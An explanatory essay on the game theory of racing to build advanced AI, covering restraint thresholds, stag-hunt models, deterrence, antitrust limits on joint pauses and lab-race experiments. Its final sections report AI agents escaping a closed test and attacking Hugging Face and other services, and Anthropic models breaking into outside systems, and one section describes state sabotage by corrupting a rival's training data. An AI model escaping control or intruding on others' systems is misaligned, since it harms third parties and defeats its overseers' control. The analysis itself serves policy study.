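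A single lab that slows down reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If the prize is less than three times the value of each lab's business, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. So Gan gives less reason than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues to expect one cautious firm to make the others cautious.

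Requiring more safety research helps, but labs use some of the extra safety to go faster. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs would raise capability research to 75%, and the risk would still be 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety spending would bring it down to 4%. If labs published every discovery immediately, they would also stop racing and stop neglecting one another's losses, since no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would speed up all of them. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they released.

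In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits. Gan expects the agreement could lower the risk but would not slow the race, because it does not limit speed and each lab would still gain as much by getting ahead.

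## When does a larger catastrophe make restraint possible?

An agreement that limited speed would last only if each lab preferred to keep to it while the others did. A large enough catastrophe can create that preference, and this is the strongest objection to the fine print argument. The catastrophe loss D does not affect a developer's choice when its rival is certain to build, but it counts in full when the rival might hold back.

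### The restraint threshold

Suppose two developers each decide whether to build. If neither does, both get 0. A developer that builds alone wins the prize unless its system causes the catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of coming first, and only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe. Each developer values the prize (W) at 100, losing to a rival (L) at −100, and the catastrophe at −900. The table shows one developer's expected payoff at two levels of risk.

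| Risk of catastrophe | Developer's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −140 |
| 5% | Build | 50 | −45 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −260 |
| 20% | Build | −100 | −180 |

At a risk of 5%, each developer does better by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and get −45, although they would each get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which *Against racing to AGI* identifies as the central assumption of people who think countries must race.

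At 20%, a developer is still better off building if its rival builds, but it is better off holding back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter goes after the stag if he expects the other to, and otherwise settles for a rabbit. The developers likewise have two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both build.

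The game changes at the risk where building alone is worth exactly nothing. There (1 − p)W equals pD, so

p = W / (W + D).

Above this threshold, a developer does better to hold back as long as its rival does.

| Catastrophe loss | Risk above which mutual restraint is stable |
|---|---|
| Equal to the prize | 50% |
| 9 times the prize | 10% |
| 99 times the prize | 1% |

The formula gives the break-even point for a company without rivals, because a developer whose rival holds back is in the same position as that company. LeCun's remark that people just don't build what they know to be unsafe can therefore be true in a race too, provided each developer expects the other to hold back.

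The loser's payoff L doesn't affect the threshold, since nobody can lose to a rival that isn't building. It does affect how much the developers have to trust each other. At a risk of 20%, building raises a developer's payoff by 80 if the rival builds and lowers it by 100 if the rival holds back, so the developer should hold back if it sees at least a 44% chance that the rival will. If L were −500 instead of −100, it would need a 71% chance. If L stayed at −100 but D were 9,900, a 4% chance would be enough. A larger catastrophe therefore lowers both the threshold and the trust that restraint requires.

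### A reply to the arms-race view

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, uses this reasoning to answer two writers who think a treaty is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control deal would be unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without using them, while building AGI is the same as using it. A country that held back could not retaliate once its rival succeeded. Ash concluded that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

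The philosopher replies that the 50% figure is right only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as victory is good. The philosopher considers nine times as bad a conservative estimate and 99 times as bad plausible. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so on the conservative estimate they should already be able to accept a mutual halt. The philosopher makes no claim about whether a halt is politically possible.

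This rules out Ash's 50%, but it doesn't show that the leaders of AI companies are in a stag hunt. The threshold depends equally on p and on how these leaders compare the catastrophe with the prize. They have published estimates of p, but nobody has measured how they make that comparison.

Readers pressed this point in the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. One suggested that the prize might be as large as the loss, or larger, because a winner could shape the whole future by its own values and might also avoid dying of old age. The philosopher replied that government officials don't consider life extension in these decisions, though the heads of laboratories might. The reader expected officials to start considering it at about the time they took extinction seriously. With Bostrom's simplest figures for longer lives, the threshold rises to 97%.

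The same reader doubted that losing would be so terrible, since a rival that shared most of a developer's values would probably preserve them. Making the loss less terrible doesn't change the threshold, but it can remove the dilemma when the risk is low. If L is 0 instead of −100 and the risk is 5%, each developer gets 2.5 when both build, slightly more than when both hold back, so neither wants a treaty.

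A third comment described a simpler game, in which everyone dies if anyone builds. Holding back can never be a mistake in that game, but only because building is certain to kill everyone. The philosopher pointed out that something similar happens at lower risks if the loser's system is dangerous too. Suppose each system independently has a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe. If both developers build, the total risk is 36% and each has an expected payoff of −324. A developer that holds back while its rival builds has an expected payoff of −260. Restraint is then better whatever the rival does, so neither developer needs to trust the other.

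### Going slower instead of stopping

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), three researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, find a similar condition for two countries in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, one of the countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with fewer precautions. Restraint therefore means developing AGI more slowly rather than forgoing it.

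The country that comes first gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of coming first falls from 50% to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of coming first and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and a coordination game with two equilibria, like the stag hunt, if it is smaller.

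Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. A country gets 60 if it and its rival both keep to the baseline pace. Accelerating alone gains it 24 but loses it c. If c is 10, it gets 74 by accelerating alone, so it accelerates. If c is 50, it would get only 34, so it keeps to the baseline. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries lose c whatever they do, so accelerating is better by 24 at any value of c.

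Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI progress as they go. Those returns can support restraint even when c is too small to do so on its own. With c at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, restraint holds if the baseline pace earns a country about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the baseline pace has to earn 14 more. So if the catastrophe alone isn't bad enough to prevent a race, the temptation to race grows as AGI gets closer.

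The game that analysts find depends on the payoffs they assume. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that each sabotages the other, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that states put survival first and concludes that superintelligence presents them with a trust dilemma instead.

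### What each player expects

Tan replies that the RAND researchers model the time before a race begins, when each side can still choose whether to cooperate. In his game, the race is already under way, and each player takes its opponent's acceleration as given.

The two models are compatible. Tan looks only at the column of the payoff table where the rival builds, and D makes no difference there. Abraham and colleagues look at both columns. If the risk is above the threshold, the models differ in what each player expects the other to do, which the payoffs alone can't determine.

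The fact that companies are racing now doesn't show that each would keep racing if the others stopped. Two developers that would each stop if the other did can go on racing for years, because racing is also an equilibrium of the stag hunt. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish player. She admits that this sounds odd, like watching chess champions play aggressively and denying that they are in a tournament.

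Company leaders' statements are also ambiguous. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But firms in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint pause to a joint race. It would be more revealing to know whether Hassabis would keep to the pause if he could secretly break it.

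### Keeping pace with safety research

When a firm breaks an agreement, its rivals usually have time to respond. A model with a single choice between building and not building leaves this out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research steadily raises the threshold above which their technology becomes dangerous, but a firm at full speed can advance faster than the threshold rises.

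A firm can race at full speed, pace (advance exactly as fast as the threshold), or pause until the threshold catches up.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. The threshold rises at half that speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, the hazard of disaster is 9% a year. A firm's expected profits grow at its profit growth rate minus the hazard.

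| What the firms do | Profit growth | Hazard | Growth minus hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Both race | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| This firm races while its rival paces | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| This firm leads and paces while its rival catches up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both firms do much better when they pace together than when they race together. A firm that races while its rival paces does slightly better still, so at any single moment the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. But a rival that sees the other firm pull ahead will race too, and growth for both falls to 1%. The prospect of that response can keep both firms pacing. Racing can also persist, because a leader that paces alone gets 0% growth instead of 1%.

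What the firms do depends on the hazard.

- Below 5% a year, racing together beats pacing together, and permanent pacing is impossible.
- Between 5% and 10%, both pacing and racing are equilibria.
- Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses less growth by slowing down with its rival than by slowing down alone. A firm that halves its speed loses 10 points of growth if it acts alone, but only 5 if its rival slows as well.

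When the hazard is high, firms won't race forever, because the leader does better by slowing down even if its rival never does. For example, it gives up 10 points of growth to avoid a 12% hazard. Firms that are level can also stop racing if one pauses and lets the other take the lead. The new leader then has its own reason to stay safe, and this protects the firm that paused because a disaster would end both firms' profits.

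Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 5%, and a 9% hazard would be enough to end perpetual racing.

Restraint can also come too late, because if the firms are already well above the threshold, their existing systems stay dangerous during a pause. Suppose, as in the same example, that the hazard is 9% and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. Two firms that are level then do better to pause only if safety research would catch up within about 15 months.

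In the model, these firms lose only their profits in a disaster, so the results show the effect of a higher hazard, not of a larger D. Owners who also counted their own deaths would have more to lose at every level of hazard, which should make pacing attractive at lower hazard levels.

#### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use new systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a system and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the system. A firm can race in secret for the whole lag. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead the rival can't close, and it earns higher profits until the catastrophe occurs.

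In the example, with a hazard of 9%, pacing survives a lag of up to about six years. With a hazard of 6%, the limit is about ten and a half months, because a firm has less to fear from racing and a shorter period of secrecy is enough to tempt it. Above a hazard of 10%, pacing survives any lag, because a firm is worse off racing even if its rival never finds out.

Secrecy also makes it harder to escape a race. With any lag, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race, no matter how high the hazard is, though Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding test of equilibrium for this result. They suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal systems.

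### Verification, assurance and a shared belief in the danger

Above the restraint threshold, a treaty doesn't strictly need penalties, because nobody gains by breaking it while the others comply. But each side still has to know the others are complying. Abraham and colleagues find that in every version of their game, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. They recommend ways for the United States and China to verify each other's commitments, and point to nuclear arms control as a precedent.

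But better monitoring doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible, and each firm would prefer to stop only after seeing its rival stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the firms trust each other moderately, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. Slightly faster detection can then eliminate the better equilibrium, stopping at once, because each firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is very fast. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

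Developers must also agree that the danger is serious. Suppose that in the opening table one developer believes the risk is 20% and the other believes it is 5%. The second expects to gain 50 by building alone, so it builds regardless of what the first does. The first knows this and builds too, because it expects −180 if it builds and −260 if it doesn't. The same thing happens if a developer puts the risk of its own system at 5% and its rival's at 20%. One confident developer is enough to undo restraint, even if everyone else's risk estimate is above the threshold.

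Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a related problem when one state is ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a pause devoted to safety removes it. Both states pause if they fear losing control of AI enough. If they fear it less, the leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard cuts corners because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A smaller advantage for the winner and some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make a mutual pause easier to sustain.

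Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the danger they perceive, and argue that this perception is rising. They cite a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. The polls measure only American public opinion, but restraint depends on the least worried developer or government.

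## Is the argument stronger for firms or for states?

Tan's players are sovereign states and Gan's are laboratories. A catastrophe could kill the people who run either, but most of the other terms in the calculation differ.

| | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|
| What losing means | A lost market, perhaps bankruptcy | At worst, lost sovereignty |
| Who bears the catastrophe | Almost entirely outsiders | Its own citizens and everyone abroad |
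| Who can punish recklessness | Courts and regulators | Only other states |
| Number of players | Several | Two in most models |
| Risk that one player adds | Often small, because others are close behind | Larger, because a state can stop all its firms |
| Whether the decision-maker's interests match the organisation's | Partly: executives may want fame or power that shareholders don't share | Partly: leaders may gain power from a victory that harms their citizens |

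Capped losses matter more for firms, while fear of losing matters more for states. Limited liability lets a firm's owners ignore any harm beyond what they invested, and very few of the people the firm endangers work there. At $10 million per life, a company of 5,000 people that counted only its employees' lives would count $50 billion of an $80 quadrillion catastrophe, which is less than a millionth. If they counted only their own citizens' lives, the US government would count about 4% of the loss and China's government about 18%. The weak reading applies to both firms and states, but much more strongly to firms.

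These shares are based on the assumption that leaders value their citizens' lives as highly as the citizens do. But leaders sometimes accept danger to their own country in return for a military advantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes how President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

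A state also has less excuse for treating its own contribution to the risk as zero. In Gan's example, if one of the three labs withdraws, the risk falls by about 15 percentage points. A government with authority over all three could remove the full 75 points by stopping them all, or somewhat less if foreign labs continued.

### What losing costs

A firm that loses the race may still have customers, and if it fails, its staff can find other jobs, but a state that loses might lose its independence. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that most military disadvantages are harmful but bearable, whereas a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely.

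If a state considers defeat exactly as bad as extinction, then L equals −D. The right-hand side of the original inequality is the added risk multiplied by D + L, so it is now zero. If the state's rival is certain to build, the state builds too, however much risk it adds.

In the earlier example, a developer that adds two points of risk loses 16 by building when D is 2,000 and losing the race is worth 0. A state that values losing at −2,000 instead gains 504. It would gain just as much if its rival's system were perfectly safe, because it fears a safe system in enemy hands as much as a deadly one. For a firm, D drops out of the calculation only when the firm adds no risk, so the middle reading covers more cases for states. But if D alone rises to 4,000, the state's gain falls to 464, so a worse catastrophe still discourages it a little, even though fear of defeat is driving it to build.

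Few rivals are hostile enough to sacrifice safety to catch up with each other. Stafford and his co-authors think Britain would be unlikely to do so if America developed a new weapon, while Russia might. In their model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology, greater hostility never lowers the risk of disaster.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a small lead may not bring dominance, but IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that such a lead could grow very quickly once AI systems do the research.

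### Mutually assured destruction

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each came to accept that it could not destroy the other without being destroyed in return. This condition, known as mutually assured destruction, depends on two features of nuclear weapons. A country can keep missiles in their silos for decades without killing anyone. And a country that fires first can expect the other side's surviving missiles to hit its own cities.

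Retaliation doesn't have to be total to deter an attack. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the United States might win an all-out war with China, but wouldn't risk losing a major city to do so. Retaliation also deters more when it is more likely. In Tan's nuclear example, with D at 1,000, a first strike had to be worth 270 when it had a 20% chance of failing to destroy the enemy's arsenal. If that chance were 90%, the strike would have to be worth 9,160.

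Hunter Ash's claim that building AGI is the same as using it would remove both features. The claim is more convincing for accidents than for conquest. A system that escapes control needs no order to attack, and it can do harm before anyone releases it. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents, most running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a closed test in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But the danger began when OpenAI ran the agents, not when it started building the model, and the company could pause its work afterwards. The developer of a far more capable system might not be able to.

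Conquest would take more steps, because the winner would have to use its AI to design new weapons, build them, and find a way to stop nuclear retaliation before its rival reacted. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of North Korea, which resists coercion although the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic resources. A losing state whose nuclear submarines survived could still deter the winner from using its advantage.

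Nuclear deterrence has no close equivalent among firms, because a company can't threaten to destroy a competitor that launches a dangerous product.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want to race to build superintelligence. It would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states know this and put their own survival first. They argue that if these assumptions hold, states have strong reasons not to race.

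The first reason is war. If a rival expects to lose its independence once the project succeeds, it may attack the data centres beforehand. The racing state could avoid this in three ways, but each has a problem:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence can do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and there would be no need to beat it.
- The project might stay secret, but satellites can see large data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
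- The rival might hold off because it expects to win, but that requires a close race, with no lead to spend on safety.

Spying creates a further dilemma. If the rival can steal the research, the lead disappears. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

The second reason is loss of control. Slow progress would give other states time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, and safety methods are most likely to fail when it does. Finally, the few people in charge of a system that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

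Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting stag hunt with example payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so even poor monitoring could support a treaty.

Another of their examples gives much less reason to expect restraint. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if it doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. If building also carried a 30% risk of an equally bad war or dictatorship, the total danger would be 37%, and the United States would need to be only 63% sure. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on how likely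 war and dictatorship are, and Katzke and Futerman don't estimate either.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to firms, though the risk of losing control of the AI does. Rival companies don't bomb each other's data centres, and a firm can make a fortune from AI without any military advantage. The concentration of power threatens a country's citizens, but it may even encourage a firm to build dangerous AI, since an ambitious executive could see that power as part of the prize.

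### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that can't retaliate after a rival builds superintelligence might still be able to stop the rival before it finishes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and they believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

A state would start by spying on its rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer virus disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment. If that didn't work, it could openly attack cooling systems and power plants with cyberweapons, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres. Burying a data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

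The more a state fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to sabotage a rival's AI project. In Tan's model, the catastrophe loss, D, cancels out because a player that waits can do nothing about its rival's system. If a state can stop that system through sabotage, D affects its choice. Suppose the rival's project carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and D is 1,000. Stopping the project avoids an expected loss of 200, so the state would accept losses of up to 200 from retaliation. If D were 2,000, it would accept up to 400.

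The threat also makes racing less rewarding. In the earlier example, a developer that added no risk gained 24 by building, with a 30% chance of winning a prize of 100. If sabotage cut that chance to 3%, the developer would gain only 2.4, and even a modest construction cost would outweigh the gain.

All this requires each state to know how close its rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether the United States or China can know this reliably. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but improvements in algorithms are harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.

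A state could make a disastrous mistake by missing a breakthrough and sabotaging the project too late, or by mistaking an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and starting a war. Each side also knows that the other might make these mistakes, which gives it a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and agreed rules about escalation to reduce the danger. But they dismiss a voluntary halt partly because nobody could verify it, and their own proposal needs much of the information that verifying a halt would require.

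A firm can't lawfully sabotage a competitor, but it can be a target of sabotage. Most advanced AI belongs to companies, so a foreign government that wanted to stop an American project would probably attack a company's data centre. That risk would give the owners a financial reason for caution, up to the value of what they could lose.

### Would an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb met secretly in Berkeley, California. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that the heat of an explosion might set off nuclear reactions in nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the oceans, destroying all complex life. Stafford and colleagues write that Teller's calculations turned out to be flawed, but the physicists kept worrying until the first test.

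The fire would spread around the world if the burning air produced heat faster than it lost it, and would otherwise go out. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues concluded that air at any temperature would lose more energy as radiation than the nitrogen reactions could supply.

Compton's limit of about three in a million was strict. The world had roughly 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a risk of that size meant about 7,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the tens of millions the war had killed.

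By Tan's reasoning, the Americans could have accepted a far higher risk. If Germany was certain to build a bomb, and a bomb could ignite the air, a German bomb would have been as likely to do so as an American one. The Americans would have added almost no risk, so the possibility of ending the world should not have affected their decision. Compton nevertheless gave that possibility overwhelming weight.

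Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test. After that, the United States could no longer use the fear of a German bomb to justify risking the ignition of the atmosphere, and it alone was creating any such risk. It had to justify the test by the calculations of that risk and by what the bomb might achieve against Japan.

This is a single case, and Compton's best-known remarks come from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, so they may not show exactly how he reasoned during the war. But the case shows that at least one leader of a wartime state project was prepared to stop it over a tiny risk of extinction. Unlike AI developers, the project's physicists could also use known physics to largely settle whether the danger was real before anyone ran the experiment.

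### When restraint is illegal

Governments can sign a treaty to slow AI development, but companies that sign a similar agreement may be breaking the law.

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts generally condemn the deal without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause looks like such a deal. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might reject them, as the Supreme Court did in 1978 when engineers argued that price competition endangered public safety.

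The legal risk depends on how the pause works. Felstead discusses a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and its competitors stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract carries the most risk, and a shared auditor that triggers the pauses falls in between. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause trustworthy are also evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement.

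In September 2026 Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" that would let competitors have certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an antitrust exemption and new regulations (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks such companies want protection from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety.

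Several current and former officials agree that existing law already allows cooperation on safety, but talking about safety is different from agreeing to slow down. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, official guidance from 2014 covers exchanging technical information about cyberattacks but doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

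A court can fine companies for pausing together but not for causing human extinction, so the threat of a fine encourages building. In the earlier stag hunt with a 20% risk, building alone has an expected payoff of −100, so building becomes more attractive than pausing only if the expected fine exceeds 100, the value of the whole prize. At a risk of 11%, just above the threshold for restraint, the payoff is −10, so an expected fine of just over a tenth of the prize would be enough. Competition law is therefore most likely to prevent a pause when the danger is only just great enough to make one possible.

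### One law for every firm

A government can remove this obstacle by passing a law that requires every developer in the country to slow down. Felstead notes that companies obeying such a law are plainly not conspiring. No authority could impose a similar requirement on states.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

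But a government that could end the race between its own firms may refuse to, even if each firm would accept a common rule, because it is afraid of losing a race with another state. Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said that only China would gain from one.

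## Do experiments and company conduct support the argument?

Trump's refusal leaves any slowdown to the companies, and how they react to growing danger partly tests the fine print argument. If a developer learns that its technology is more dangerous than it thought, then on the weak reading it slows down, but by less than the danger warrants. On the middle reading it carries on as before, and on the strong reading it speeds up.

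The result depends on what the developer has learned. The middle reading concerns the size of a catastrophe, and a developer that ignores size may still slow down when a catastrophe becomes more likely, as Tan's players do. Developers learn mostly about likelihood from accidents. A company that slows down after an accident therefore contradicts the strong reading, but its behaviour can fit either the weak or the middle one.

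### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paid people to race each other online. Each participant ran an imaginary company with one rival. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

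The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had acted unsafely. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had acted unsafely in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. The loser faced no such risk and kept the points from each round.

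Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting any data, the two researchers registered the prediction that people would act more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no such difference. People did act unsafely more often at 10%, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the others had played. It also had a higher share of South Africans, 69% compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in unsafe behaviour is only just statistically significant in a simple comparison, and it is not significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

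The rival's last move mattered more. After an unsafe choice by the rival, the odds that a participant would act unsafely were about 2.4 times as high as after a safe one. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just acted safely, the one who was behind was more likely to act unsafely next, but this result was significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. Among people who had just acted unsafely, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to act unsafely again. The researchers didn't plan any of these analyses in advance, so the results need to be replicated.

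The experiment changed the probability of the loss but never its size, so the participants' indifference between a 60% and a 90% risk is weaker support for the middle reading than it seems. A player who always acted safely was also in no danger, whatever the rival did, whereas in Tan's race a player who holds back can die from the rival's system. The reason for ignoring D in Tan's model was therefore absent from the experiment. In the researchers' own theoretical model, the best strategy at 90% is to start safely and then copy the rival, and nobody would have acted unsafely if everybody had followed it.

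The participants therefore responded to danger much less than their own interests required, even though none of the harm fell on anyone else. They seem to have focused more on their rivals than on the risk. If company executives do the same, they could race without reasoning about extinction at all.

A closer test of the fine print argument would wipe out both players' earnings whenever either had a setback, and would vary how much they had to lose. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to as many as five players and had seven AI models play it, but each player still risked only their own earnings. The models' play is also a poor guide to how a company weighs danger. Models that could recite the rules often lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected winnings, and rewording the task without changing the rules could change their later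 choices. Even a shared-loss version with human players would put only a few pounds at risk, rather than anyone's life.

### Polluters with less to lose

Research on industrial pollution covers real companies with much more money at stake. In 1998 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Bestfoods*, a case about who pays to clean up after a polluting subsidiary. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, a parent company is liable if it manages the operations that cause the pollution, but taking an active part in the subsidiary's general affairs isn't normally enough. Lower courts had applied different standards, so the ruling gave some parent companies more protection and changed little for others.

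Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure the protection's effect. They took the change in emissions at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection and subtracted the change at other subsidiaries over the same period. This removes trends that affected both groups, such as a recession or a new national rule. The protection raised toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The subsidiaries spent less on equipment and methods that reduce pollution, and did not produce more. Sussman's *Discussion* (2019) of an earlier version of the paper put the fall in pollution control during production at 15% to 17%.

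This is what Shavell's theory predicts for companies with less to lose, so the study is good evidence for the mechanism behind the weak reading. It doesn't test the middle reading, because Akey and Appel compared companies with more and less protection rather than small and large harms above the same limit.

The result probably carries over to an AI disaster that bankrupts a developer but leaves its owners alive. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion. At $10 million per life, a company worth $1 trillion could pay compensation for at most 100,000 deaths. Its shareholders would then have lost their whole investment, and they would lose no more of it if ten million people died.

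Extinction differs from pollution because the owners would die too. The 5% to 9% figure therefore can't be used to predict how they would treat that danger, and fear for their own lives could make them more careful. Pollution is also a routine by-product that people can measure every year, while a developer may never see any sign of the catastrophe it is risking.

### What AI companies did in 2026

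In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones resumed. OpenAI said that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

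Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems too. In August the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

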